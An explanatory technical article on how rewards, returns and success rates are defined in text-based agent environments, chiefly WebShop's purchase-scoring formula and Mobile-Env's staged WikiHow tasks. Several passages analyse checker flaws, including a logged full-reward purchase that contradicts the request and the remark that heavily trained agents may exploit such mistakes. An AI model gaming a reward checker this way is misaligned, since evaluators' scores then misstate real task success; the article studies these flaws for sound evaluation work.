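# How rewards are defined and obtained in text-based agent environments

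## Rewards, returns and value estimates in text environments

A text-based environment is a simulated task setting in which a program reads text, such as web pages, app screens or descriptions of rooms, and acts by typing commands or choosing from listed actions. Researchers use these environments to train and test language agents, which are systems that use a large language model to pick actions. Training and testing both usually depend on a reward, which is a number that another program computes from what the agent did. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that adjust an agent so that it collects more reward.

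A standard example is *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a simulated online store with about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon and about 12,000 shopping requests written by crowd workers. The agent receives a request, looks for a suitable product and buys it. A program then compares the product with the request and issues the reward, so no person has to inspect the purchase. A checker is any program, model or person that does this job.

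### One shopping episode

Suppose an agent is asked to buy a red cotton shirt in size M for under 30 dollars and finishes in four steps. It searches for "red cotton shirt", opens an item from the results, chooses the option "red, M" and buys the shirt. The text it reads before each step is an observation, and the step itself is an action. The whole attempt is an episode, and its record is a trajectory. In the WebShop experiments in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an episode also ends if the agent has not bought anything after 15 actions, and the agent then gets no reward.

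For a language model, one action is a whole passage of text, often some reasoning followed by a command. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) therefore describes two nested decision problems, one over turns and one over the tokens (word fragments) inside each turn. In the shopping example, a step is a turn.

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The store is partially observable because the agent sees one page at a time and never sees the checker's list of attributes for each product. Agents partly make up for this by keeping a history of what they have read and done.

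### Return and discounting

Write r_t for the reward that follows the action at step t. The return at step t, G_t, is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. A reward counts in full however late it comes if γ = 1, while only the immediate reward counts if γ = 0.

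It is easiest to compute returns backwards, because each one equals the reward at that step plus γ times the next return. If only the purchase pays, and it pays 1, the shirt episode looks like this:

| Step | Action | Reward | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | search | 0 | 1 | 0.729 |
| 1 | open an item | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | choose the option | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | buy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

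Discounting does little harm over four steps, but the choice of γ matters more in longer episodes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts typical agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns. In a 100-step episode with a single reward of 1 at the end, the return at the first step is about 0.37 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.00003 with γ = 0.9.

Neither column of returns shows how much each step contributed to the outcome. At γ = 1, every action gets the same return, including unnecessary ones. At γ = 0.9, later actions get higher returns only because they came later, although a good earlier search may have contributed most to the outcome. Determining each step's contribution is called the credit assignment problem.

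### Sparse rewards and delayed rewards

The reward in the shirt episode is sparse, because it is zero at three out of four steps, and delayed, because the reward that the search earned arrived only with the purchase. The two properties occur together so often that people use the words interchangeably. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) criticize this confusion in the literature in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

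Sparse and delayed rewards can occur separately. If only one of a thousand buttons on a page gives a reward of 1, and clicking it gives the reward immediately and ends the episode, the reward is sparse because nearly every attempt earns zero, but it is not delayed. When an agent sells one item at every step and receives each payment ten steps later, the rewards are delayed but not sparse, since a payment arrives at every step once the first ones come in. An agent that credits each payment to its latest action will misjudge the value of its actions.

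Pignatelli and colleagues also give a formal measure of sparsity that does not involve time. For a given policy, or rule for choosing actions, it measures how much knowing the agent's action in a state changes the distribution of returns from that state, on average. An environment is sparse if this change is tiny even for the policy that makes it largest, which means that actions hardly ever affect the outcome.

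Rewards can be sparse within an episode, coming only at the end, or sparse across episodes, with most episodes earning nothing. If a shopping environment rewards only a perfect purchase, a weak agent gets zero in almost every episode. If it also gives partial reward for near misses, the reward still comes only at the end, but most episodes earn some. Yao and colleagues tested a fixed rule that pastes the request into the search box and buys the first result without choosing any options. It bought a fully correct product about 10% of the time, yet its average reward was 0.456.

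There is some theoretical evidence that rare rewards slow learning more than late ones do. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, analysed a model simple enough to solve with equations. An agent chooses a series of velocities and earns a high reward only if it stops close to a target. The reward is rare because few end points are close enough, and late because almost all of it depends on the end point. Learning time grew exponentially with the number of dimensions and with the initial distance between the agent's average end point and the target, but not with the number of moves. Having many moves only added a fairly short second phase, in which an agent that already reached the target straightened its path.

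The result applies only loosely to shopping agents. In the model, the agent's actions don't affect what it sees next, whereas a bad search leaves a shopping agent with a bad list of results. The equations also average learning over a very large number of episodes, which removes the effect of chance, and chance is much of what makes late rewards hard to use. When a careless purchase follows a good search, the final reward of zero counts against both, and the agent needs many episodes to learn which one was at fault.

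### Kinds of reward

The checker computes an outcome reward once, from the result of the episode. The simplest outcome reward is the success signal, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent completed the whole task. A partial-credit reward is an outcome reward between 0 and 1, equal to the share of requirements met. The shirt request has four requirements: cotton, red, size M and under 30 dollars. An agent that buys a red cotton shirt for 25 dollars in size L meets three of them and gets 0.75. WebShop's rule is similar, with an extra factor for buying the wrong type of product.

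An intermediate reward arrives during the episode. For example, the store might give a reward of 0.2 as soon as the agent opens an item that fits the request. With γ = 0.9, this raises the return at the first step of the successful episode from 0.729 to 0.909. It also gives a return of 0.18 to an agent that opens the right item but never buys it.

A shaped reward is the task reward plus extra terms that the designers add to make learning easier. In *VH-GPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give their agent 10 for a perfect WebShop purchase and subtract 0.1 for every action in an invalid format, so a perfect purchase with one invalid action earns 9.9 in training. A shaped reward can also be intermediate, since "shaped" describes why a reward exists and "intermediate" describes when it arrives. The 0.2 for opening a suitable item could well be both.

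### The value of a state and of an action

A return describes a single episode, and the agent's trainers know it only once the episode ends. A value is an expected return, which is the average return over all the ways the episode might continue. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its current policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy.

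Take the moment when the agent has opened a suitable shirt but not yet chosen an option. Say that it picks the right option half of the time and a wrong size the other half, that it buys in either case, and that only a perfect purchase pays. With γ = 0.9,

Q(item page, right option) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Q(item page, wrong size) = 0.9 × 0 = 0

V(item page) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45

Neither choice brings any reward at that step, but their Q values differ by 0.9, so the agent can use them to tell which choice is better. The advantage of an action is its Q value minus V, here +0.45 for the right option and −0.45 for the wrong one. Many training methods use the advantage directly. Values also depend on the policy. If the agent learns to pick the right option nine times out of ten, V(item page) rises to 0.81, and earlier estimates are out of date.

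In a real environment nobody knows these probabilities, so the values must be estimated from experience. A value model is any learned or stored estimate of this kind, such as a neural network or a table of average returns from past episodes that passed through the same state. It provides an estimate of the final reward before the episode ends.

Value estimates are used both in training and in acting. The first WebShop agents that Yao and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning included a network that estimated V from the current page, and training made an action more likely when the return exceeded that estimate. Choudhury also used estimates while the agent was acting. At each turn, the language model wrote 16 candidate responses, and the agent used the one with the highest estimated Q. A model that scores individual steps for these purposes is called a process reward model.

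A value model estimates the reward, which is only a proxy for the task. If the model mispredicts the reward the checker would give, that is an estimation error, and more or better experience may correct it. If the checker ignores fabric, even a perfect value model will not give a polyester shirt a lower value when the task calls for another fabric. This is a specification error, a mismatch between the reward as defined and the task as intended, and no amount of experience with the same checker will reveal it.

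### Who sees the reward

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the store's software responds to each action with the next page, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over. The language model does not necessarily see the reward. In that paper's formal description, the agent acts on a history of only observations and actions, whereas the histories that Pignatelli and colleagues define also include past rewards. The difference is slight within a single WebShop episode, because the only reward comes with the purchase, which ends the episode. It matters more when there are intermediate rewards, because an agent that can read them learns during the episode whether it is making progress.

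Yao and colleagues measured how much an agent would gain from seeing WebShop's reward before buying. They built an oracle with access to the hidden reward function. It went through every search result, tried every combination of options and bought the best. The oracle used the same search queries as the fixed rule but raised the success rate from 9.6% to 85.4%, so the task is far easier for an agent that can query the reward function while it shops.

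The training algorithm receives the reward after the episode, and this reward may differ from the one the environment computed. Yao and colleagues trained on the partial-credit reward itself. Li and colleagues discard partial credit for training and reward only perfect purchases, and *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) likewise trains on success alone. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026), the software attaches the outcome reward to the last token the model wrote in the episode, and the training method has to spread it over everything earlier.

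The evaluator, who reports how well the agent performs, may use the partial credit again. In the set-up of Li and colleagues, the shirt in size L receives an environment score of 0.75, a training reward of 0 and a verdict of failure. All three are correct, and "the reward on WebShop" could refer to any of them.

### Mean reward and success rate

Evaluators usually report two figures for WebShop. The task score is the average reward over all episodes, multiplied by 100. The success rate is the percentage of episodes with a reward of exactly 1. The two figures are equal in environments where the reward is always 0 or 1, but with partial credit they can rank agents differently. An agent that earns 0.8 on every task has a score of 80 and a success rate of 0%, while an agent that earns 1 on six out of ten tasks and 0 on the rest has a score of 60 and a success rate of 60%.

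The link between the figures is simple arithmetic:

mean reward = success rate + (1 − success rate) × mean reward of the failed episodes

This makes it possible to calculate the average reward for failures from published results. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters using GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task. The smaller model reached a score of 85.98 and a success rate of 71.62%, and the larger one reached 83.35 and 71.61%. The success rates are practically equal, so the difference in score comes from the failures, which earned about 0.51 on average for the smaller model and 0.41 for the larger one. Scores varied by two or three points between training runs, so this difference may be due to chance.

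In an older experiment, Yao and colleagues added reinforcement learning to an agent that had learned by imitating people. Its score rose from 59.9 to 62.4, but its success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. The same calculation shows that the whole gain came from failed episodes, whose average reward rose from about 0.43 to 0.47.

Whether the score or the success rate is more useful depends on the purpose. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) defends the score because it distinguishes near misses from hopeless attempts, which is useful to someone improving an agent. A customer who needs size M will care more about the success rate. Neither measure discounts later rewards, so a perfect purchase at the fourteenth step counts as much as one at the fourth. With γ = 0.9, the return at the first step would be 0.25 for the later purchase and 0.73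 for the earlier one. The paper therefore reports the average number of steps separately.

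## How WebShop computes its reward

A crowd worker wrote each shopping request in WebShop to describe one particular product, the target. The software stores a list, called the goal, of what the request is meant to contain. When the agent buys something, the checker compares the purchase with the goal, not with the text of the request. The reward therefore depends on how Yao and colleagues made the goals as well as on their formula.

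### From a product to a request

Each product in the store comes from Amazon and has a title, a description, a price and sometimes buying options, such as sizes or colours. Options are easy for a program to compare because they are buttons with fixed labels. Other properties, such as being waterproof, appear only in the text, so Yao and colleagues first had to compile them into a list.

WebShop takes its product attributes from bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words, in product titles and descriptions. It scores each bigram with TF-IDF, which is high for phrases that are frequent in one text but rare in the others. The 200 highest-scoring bigrams in each product category were then reviewed by hand, and those that made no sense as a property were removed. "Dry skin" stayed because a cream can be good for dry skin, while "oz ml" was removed as meaningless and "hair color" as too vague.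 This left 670 attributes, and each product has about three of them on average.

Next, a crowd worker saw a sampled product's title, category, attributes and options, and wrote an instruction for a shopping agent. The worker had to describe the product faithfully without copying the whole title. The software added a price limit somewhat above the product's price.

One of the resulting requests is for a black-and-blue sneaker that is good in rainy weather, has puffy soles and costs less than 90 dollars. The goal behind it contains two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour "black and blue") and the 90-dollar limit. The request paraphrases both attributes. If a worker paraphrases badly, the request won't match the goal, and the checker will still use the goal.

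### The formula

The reward for a purchase is

r = r_type × (a + o + p) / (A + O + 1)

Here A is the number of attributes in the goal and O is the number of options. The purchase matches a of the attributes and o of the options. The price term p is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise, and the 1 in the denominator counts this price requirement. The type factor r_type ranges from 0 to 1 and lowers the reward when the agent buys the wrong kind of product.

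The sneaker request has four requirements, so each is worth a quarter of the reward. The purchases in this table are invented, but the goal is the real one:

| Purchase | Attributes | Options | Price | Type factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterproof sneakers with soft soles, black and blue chosen, 80 dollars | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same sneakers, no colour chosen | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
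| The same sneakers, black and blue chosen, 95 dollars | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Waterproof shoe covers with soft soles, black and blue chosen, 20 dollars | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The agent gets credit for a colour only if it clicks that colour option. A product description that mentions the colour, such as "black and blue", is not enough, and Yao and colleagues warned the human shoppers about this.

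Because the formula divides by the number of requirements, the same mistake lowers the reward by different amounts in different tasks. Forgetting the option lowers it by 0.25 here, but by 0.33 when the goal has only one attribute and one option. Every goal has a price requirement, which is usually the easiest to meet because the agent can read both the price and the limit. When a goal has one attribute and no options, any product of the right type within the price limit earns at least 0.5.

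### The type factor

The reward includes a type factor to distinguish between different kinds of product that otherwise match. Without it, an agent could earn a high reward for an absurd purchase. Yao and colleagues give the example of butter and plant-based meat, which may both be cruelty-free, free of genetically modified ingredients and sold in packs of two.

WebShop compares the purchased product with the target product mainly by title. A language-processing program picks out the nouns and proper nouns in both titles, and WebShop scores their overlap from 0 to 1. It also checks whether the two products belong to the same categories.

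There are two conflicting published versions of how the checker turns these results into a factor. One is in the appendix to the WebShop paper, by Yao and colleagues. Yang (2023), a co-author of that paper, repeated it unchanged in a master's thesis, *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World*. The other is in *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a paper about agents that learn from their own past attempts. The category checks also have different names. The WebShop appendix compares the store's five broad categories and Amazon's finer ones, while *ExpeL* compares the category and the "query", the search term used to collect the product from Amazon.

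| Title overlap | Category checks | Factor in Yao and colleagues | Factor in Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any result | 0 | 0 |
| above 0, below 0.1 | any result | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | both fail | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | at least one passes | 1 | 1 |
| above 0.2 | both pass | 0.5 | 1 |
| above 0.2 | at least one fails | 1 | 1 |

The version in the WebShop appendix must be a misprint, because it can reward a less similar product more than the target itself. If the agent buys the target with the right options, the titles overlap completely and both category checks pass, so the factor would be 0.5 and the reward could not exceed 0.5. A less similar product could earn 1.

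Logged purchases from the running environment support the other version. In one, the agent was looking for an eyeshadow brush set and bought an item with a title overlap of 0.15. Both category checks failed, and the factor was 0.5. In another, a wall-mounted coat rack also had an overlap of 0.15, but one check passed and the factor was 1. Many purchases with a high overlap and two passed checks got a factor of 1. Under the appendix's rule, they would have gotten 0.5.

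Even the working version can give odd rewards. One logged request was for fluoride-free toothpaste under $40, and the agent bought some for $9.22. The titles of the goal product and the purchased product had hardly any nouns in common, with an overlap of 0.06, so the reward was multiplied by 0.1. The goal also included an option that the product's page did not offer. The reward was 0.07, though most customers would have accepted the purchase.

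The factor can also be too generous. An agent asked to buy a lightweight Windows desktop PC bought a portable solid-state drive for $49.99. One category check passed, so the factor was 1 even though the overlap was only 0.11. The drive lacked the one requested attribute but met the price limit, so the reward was 0.5, seven times the reward for the toothpaste.

### What the agent can and cannot see

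The agent receives no reward while it shops, and it cannot see the goal or the list of attributes attached to each product. The attributes do come from text that the agent can read, so if "waterproof" is on a product's hidden list, the title or description probably mentions it. But the agent cannot know which words of the request became attributes, which became options and which were left out of the goal. In the toothpaste example, nothing in the request suggested that the goal contained an option.

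WebShop does not use product images to compute the reward, and Yao and colleagues told their human shoppers not to use them either. Their example was a shopper who wants blue ankle socks in size 11. One pair looks right in the photograph, but its text mentions neither the colour nor the size. Another pair offers both as options, so it is the better match under the reward function.

The agent gets the full reward of 1 for any product that passes every test, even if it isn't the target. For example, many products may satisfy a request for a red shirt, even though the worker had a specific one in mind. The target still affects the reward because the type factor compares a product's title with the target's title, not with the request. A suitable shirt can therefore lose most of its reward if its seller describes it in unusual words.

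Some options make the target too easy to find. Yang mentions the label "d17(dedicated right, back)", which is so specific that an agent can use it to find the product and ignore the rest of the instruction. Attributes such as "easy to use", by contrast, fit so many products that they barely narrow the search.

### How closely the reward follows human judgment

Yao and colleagues tested the checker on purchases made by people. They took 100 trajectories from average crowd workers and 100 from the best ones, whom they call experts, and scored every purchase again by hand. They compared their scores with the automatic rewards only after they had finished scoring.

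The manual scores used the same formula and the same four kinds of requirement. They differed mainly because they also gave credit for synonyms and similar wording. For example, if the goal included "lightweight" and the product's text contained "easy carry", the attribute counted as met. A shopper who chose blue when cyan was requested and available still got no credit for the colour.

The average workers scored 74.9 out of 100 automatically and 76.3 by hand, with a correlation of 0.856 between the two sets of scores. The experts scored 81.5 automatically and 89.9 by hand, with a correlation of 0.773. For average workers, 87% of the automatic scores were within 10% of the manual ones. Most of the disagreement came from synonyms and similar words that the checker failed to match.

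The gap is larger for the experts. They fell 18.5 points short of a perfect automatic score, but 8.4 of those points disappeared when a person did the scoring, so nearly half of their apparent shortfall came from how the checker matches words. This matters when comparing agents with the human score, because an agent can outscore people partly by choosing products whose wording the checker recognizes.

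Yang also tried to repair the matching. The revised reward keeps the formula but accepts synonyms and similar word forms, and it searches all of the product's text. Under the original rule, a product with "organic" in its title gets no credit for it if the goal lists "organic" as an option and the product has no such button. Under the revised rule it does. Yang scored the same 200 trajectories again:

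| Shoppers | Scoring | Attributes | Options | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Original checker | 71.7 | 50.5 | 72.4 |
| Average | Revised checker | 74.1 | 55.0 | 74.9 |
| Average | Person | 75.3 | 57.0 | 76.3 |
| Expert | Original checker | 78.1 | 56.1 | 81.5 |
| Expert | Revised checker | 85.2 | 64.9 | 87.7 |
| Expert | Person | 88.2 | 66.8 | 89.9 |

The revised checker closes most of the gap. It still misses some matches, such as "three" and "3", and can pick the wrong synonyms for a word like "blue", which may be a colour or a mood.

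The table gives average workers an original score of 72.4, but the WebShop paper and another chapter of the same thesis give 74.9, which the table lists as the revised checker's score. The other columns suggest that 72.4 is correct. For average workers, the person's scores were 3.6 points higher than the original checker's on attributes and 6.5 higher on options. An original score of 74.9 would make the overall difference only 1.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with those gaps. Among experts, differences of 10.1 and 10.7 went with an overall difference of 8.4. If 72.4 is right, the original checker scored average workers about 4 points lower than the person did, and the agreement was somewhat worse than the paper reports.

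Yao and colleagues conclude that the automatic reward is a reasonably close lower bound on real performance, since the manual score was never below the automatic one. But a lower manual score was very unlikely, because the person followed the checker's formula with an additional reason to give credit and no additional reason to take it away. The study is good evidence about missed synonyms but weak evidence about purchases that the checker rewards and a customer would return.

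WebShop can give full reward to a purchase that doesn't match the request. One logged request asked for a medium T-shirt with long sleeves, and the agent earned the full reward of 1 for a shirt with "Short Sleeve" in its title, probably because "long sleeve" was on the shirt's hidden list or elsewhere in its text. Nobody seems to have measured how common these cases are. The 200 trajectories came from people who had not been trained on the reward thousands of times, as an agent is, so they may contain fewer purchases that exploit the checker's mistakes than an agent's trajectories would.

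### Versions of the environment

*Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, by WebShop's creators, lists the reward's imperfect agreement with human evaluation among the environment's shortcomings and proposes a new reward that recognizes synonyms. *T2PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, still uses the original formula four years after WebShop came out.

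Results computed with the same formula may not be comparable, because researchers have changed other parts of the environment, such as how prices are set. Some products have a price range, such as 15.13 to 17.44 dollars, and the original software draws a price at random from that range. It also draws the price limit in the request at random, so the same purchase could pass the price test in one run and fail it in another. Zhao and colleagues replaced both random draws with averages, so that every run has the same prices. They expect this to make little difference on average, but the result for a single task may change.

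Zhao and colleagues also showed the agent ten products per results page instead of three, because newer language models can read more text at once. But Yang gives ten for the original store too, so the three presumably came from a later copy of the software. With ten products per page, the agent needs fewer clicks to look through the results, which helps when steps are limited.

The number of products also varies. The sample run in Yao and colleagues' instructions for the software loads 1,000 products and 6,910 goals, while the full version has 1.18 million products and roughly 12,000 requests. Searching is much harder in the full store. According to Yang, pasting the request into the search box puts the target on the first page of results in nearly a third of cases, but more than half of the time the target is not among the top 50. In a store with 1,000 products, the top 50 are a twentieth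 of the stock. However, a small store has fewer products besides the target that would earn the full reward. A score is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which store they used.

Test sets also differ in size. Yao and colleagues tested on 500 requests, and Zhao and colleagues tested on 100. At a success rate of around 40%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for 500 requests and 5 for 100, so small differences between papers could be due to chance.

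Some researchers change the reward during training. Like Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues subtract 0.1 for badly formatted output, so counting only training rewards of exactly 1 as successes would miss some perfect purchases. Wang and colleagues also define the task score as 10 times the average reward, instead of 100 times. This is evidently a slip, because the reward cannot exceed 1 and they report scores as high as 93.84.

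Two accounts by WebShop's own creators report different success rates for an oracle that has access to the hidden reward and uses the request as its search query. The rate is 85.4% in the WebShop paper and 52.6% in Yang's thesis. This may be because the paper describes an oracle that tries every combination of options, while the thesis only mentions trying all available options. A product with separate buttons for size and colour needs the right combination, so an oracle that tested one option at a time would miss many perfect purchases.

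The formula can also be used outside the simulation, though not automatically. Yao and colleagues let their agents shop on the live Amazon and eBay sites, using software that stopped before placing an order. Products there lack WebShop's attribute lists, and the researchers scored the agents' choices for 100 requests by hand, using the same formula. Scoring by hand is manageable for a test but impractical for training, which takes many thousands of episodes.

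## How the WikiHow task set pays for completed stages

Each task in the WikiHow set is a series of stages, and the agent gets a reward for every stage it completes. It can therefore earn several rewards in one episode, whereas WebShop gives only one, when the agent buys something. The tasks take place in the Android app of WikiHow, a website with more than 340,000 how-to articles. *Mobile-Env* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes both the tasks and the platform that runs them, also called Mobile-Env. The platform runs the app on an emulated phone, sends the contents of the screen to the agent, carries out the agent's taps and typing, and issues the rewards.

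### The stored app and its tasks

A live app changes from week to week, which would make results hard to compare, so Zhang and colleagues saved a large part of WikiHow. Their crawler followed links from the home page and stored 107,448 pages. When the app requests a page, the software returns the stored copy. An open-source search engine builds the search result pages from article titles, much as in WebShop, because nobody can store every possible result page in advance.

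Most of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested read the screen as text. Android keeps a tree of the elements on the screen, called the view hierarchy, and the software lists the visible ones as numbered elements in simplified HTML. The agent can click or type into a numbered element, scroll, go back or give an answer in words. An episode fails after 15 steps. When the researchers' colleagues tried the tasks by hand, they finished most of them within five steps.

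The tasks come from 16 templates, one for each kind of stage, such as searching for an article or bookmarking it. A template has gaps for details like the article's title or the author's name. The software fills the gaps and joins stages together where one leads directly to the next. X-LANCE's *WikiHow Task Set*, the documentation from the Shanghai laboratory that maintains the tasks, lists 13 combinations of stages in the current test set of 150 tasks. The average task has 2.68 stages. There are three types:

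- 59 cross-page tasks, in which the agent only moves between pages
- 51 in-page tasks, which end with an operation on an article, such as rating or sharing it
- 40 question-answering tasks, in which the agent reads an article and answers a question about it

A larger set has 577 tasks, but the laboratory tested only 150 to save money. Older results come from a different selection. Rememberer, an agent that stores value estimates from past episodes, ran on 70 tasks. According to the change log by Zhang (2023), first author of the Mobile-Env paper, the cross-page and question-answering tasks were added in December 2023, so scores from before and after that date are not comparable.

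### Search, open, share

Eleven of the 150 tasks ask the agent to search for an article, open it and share it. One of the paper's examples is about hiding ear gauges, a kind of jewellery worn in stretched piercings. The template for its first stage names the topic plainly: search for an article on how to hide gauges. Zhang and colleagues found such instructions too easy for language models, so they had people and ChatGPT reword them. A successful episode could go like this:

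| Action | Stage completed | Reward | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type "hide gauges" into the search box | Search | 1 | "How to hide gauges may be helpful." |
| Click the article in the results | Open | 1 | "Share the article to other apps." |
| Click the share button | Share | 1 | None, because the task is complete |

The table uses a reward of 1 for each stage, an assumption that fits the averages Zhang and colleagues report. The success signal depends only on the last stage. If the agent opens the right article but never finds the share button, it gets a reward of 2, but the episode counts as a failure.

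Unlike in WebShop, the maximum reward varies by task. Twenty-five of the tasks end when the agent opens the article, so a perfect episode in those tasks earns a reward of 2, the same as a failed episode in the example above. The average reward over all tasks therefore gives more weight to longer tasks and doesn't measure how many tasks the agent finished.

The intermediate instructions also give the agent information about its progress. In the published prompts, the agent sees a description of the whole task from the start, plus the current instruction, which is blank at first. It does not see the reward, but when a new instruction appears, it can infer that it has completed the previous stage. A shopping agent in WebShop gets no such confirmation after a good search.

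This confirmation helps only if the agent responds to it. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5, one made for chat and one made to follow single instructions. The single-instruction version seemed more likely to ignore the latest instruction and keep working on an old one. It completed 35% of the in-page tasks, against 49% for the chat version, but did slightly better on cross-page tasks.

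### How the platform detects a completed stage

Android has no built-in rewards or episodes. *AndroidEnv* (Toyama, Hamel and colleagues, 2021) adds them through task files, and Mobile-Env extends that platform. A task file specifies which app to open, how to reset the phone between attempts, what earns a reward and when the episode ends. In one example, the platform opens the clock app, and once the agent has set an alarm, it gives the reward and ends the episode.

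AndroidEnv can read rewards from the system log, which records messages from the apps and the operating system. AndroidEnv's *Tasks*, a guide to writing task files, gives the full file for the puzzle game 2048. That file's reward rule is a text pattern that matches the word "reward" followed by a colon and a number, so the log line "reward: 1.0" gives the agent a reward of 1. A file can also list several patterns, each with a fixed reward, so AndroidEnv already allowed rewards for intermediate steps.

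The game writes these lines only because the developers found where its source code computes the score and added a command to log it. This is easy with an open-source game but impractical with most commercial apps, because their source code isn't public.

Mobile-Env gets around this by using evidence besides the log to determine whether a stage is complete. It can check for text or icons on the screen and for particular elements in the view hierarchy. It can also check what the agent writes to the user, which makes question-answering tasks possible. X-LANCE's *Mobile-Env*, the platform's documentation, lists three ways to compare a reply with the expected answer: an exact text pattern, an approximate text match, and a comparison of numerical representations of the two texts.

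The author of a task file can combine these signals with AND and OR, and can require one event to happen before another. In an online shop, for example, the event "order placed" might count only after the event "all fields filled in". A rule for the second stage of the gauges task could look like this (the rule is invented, but the platform supports every part of it):

article opened = (title in the view hierarchy OR title in the screen text) AND share button in the view hierarchy

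required beforehand: search completed

After each step, the platform checks whether the agent has already completed the search during the episode. If so, it evaluates the rest of the rule. Without the condition on order, an agent that reached the article by another route could earn the reward for the second stage before finishing the first.

An OR condition might reward the agent twice for opening one article if the platform finds the title in the view hierarchy at one check and in the screen text at the next. In October 2023 X-LANCE added a setting that can prevent this. An AND condition can leave the agent with no reward, because its two signals may arrive at slightly different times and are then never both present at the same time. Since July 2024 the platform has been able to hold one signal in memory until another event clears it.

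Checking also takes time. In X-LANCE's measurements, reading the view hierarchy took 2.5 seconds on average, recognizing the text on the screen took 0.4 seconds, and taking a screenshot took 0.02 seconds. A task designer has to weigh how much frequent checks slow down each episode against the risk of missing a page that the agent leaves quickly.

### Why the reward depends on results

Zhang and colleagues reward the results of the agent's actions, such as the right page being open. Comparing the actions with a recording of a person doing the task would be simpler, but it works badly for apps. There are usually several ways to reach the same result, and the recording contains only one of them, so an agent could do everything right and still get a low score.

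To rate an article, the agent has to reach buttons at the very bottom of a long page. Mobile-Env reports that nearly all of the models failed at this. They scrolled for a while, then clicked on something else to try to get there sooner, and ran out of steps. The link to the article's reference list is a shortcut that jumps almost to the bottom of the page. If the agent were graded against a recording of someone scrolling, clicking that link would count as a mistake. Under Mobile-Env's rules, an agent that takes the shortcut gets the same reward as one that scrolls, and has more steps left.

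The reward depends only on what the rules mention, so an agent that bookmarks three unrelated articles on its way to the right one loses no reward, though it uses extra steps. The agent also doesn't need to recognize when it has finished, because the list of actions has no command for declaring a task complete. If it presses the required share button by accident, it succeeds as soon as the platform detects the press.

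The question-answering tasks have a related weakness, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A language model may know the answer from its training data and give it without reading the article. They had not found an efficient way to detect this. This is a specification error, because the task is meant to test reading, but a reply can match the expected answer even if the agent never read the article.

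Mobile-Env also checks for results while the episode is running, because many WikiHow stages leave little or no trace on the phone. If an agent opens an author's page and then moves on, the final screen won't show that it was there. Inspecting the phone afterwards is enough for tasks that make a lasting change, such as adding an appointment to the calendar. The platform also has to detect a completed stage immediately so that it can give the agent the next instruction.

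Checking at the end of an episode has the advantage of showing whether the result lasted. If a rule rewards an agent as soon as it bookmarks an article, the agent keeps the reward even if its next click removes the bookmark. The WikiHow template reduces this risk by including an instruction to open the list of bookmarks afterwards. For tasks with lasting effects, checking both during the episode and at the end would be safer.

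### Mean reward and success in the 2024 results

Zhang and colleagues report the mean reward per episode and the success rate. In their 2024 results, the open model LLaMA-3-70B did best on both, with a mean reward of 2.10 and a success rate of 47.33%. GPT-4 followed with 2.01 and 43.33%, and Claude 3 Opus with 1.94 and 40.67%. These models are long out of date, but the results still show how the two measures can differ.

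The clearest case is a comparison of two prompt formats for GPT-3.5. Each prompt included two worked examples. In the multi-turn format, the examples looked like an earlier conversation, with the screens as the user's messages and the actions as the model's replies. In the single-turn format, everything was in one long message from the user. The single-turn format had the higher mean reward, 1.81 against 1.79, but a success rate of only 28.67%, against 37.33%. Converting the percentages into numbers of tasks shows where the difference arose:

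| Task type | Tasks | Mean reward, multi-turn | Mean reward, single-turn | Completed, multi-turn | Completed, single-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-page | 59 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 23 | 24 |
| In-page | 51 | 2.29 | 2.16 | 25 | 14 |
| Question answering | 40 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 8 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 1.79 | 1.81 | 56 | 43 |

The single-turn agent completed 13 fewer tasks in all, but it made up for the lost reward by getting further in the cross-page tasks.

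Each in-page task has three stages: searching for an article, opening it and performing one operation on it. If each stage gives a reward of 1 and a successful episode earns all three rewards, the failed episodes earned 1.61 on average in the multi-turn format and 1.84 in the single-turn format. So when the single-turn agent failed, it had usually found and opened the article but not completed the operation, which still earned it two thirds of the full reward.

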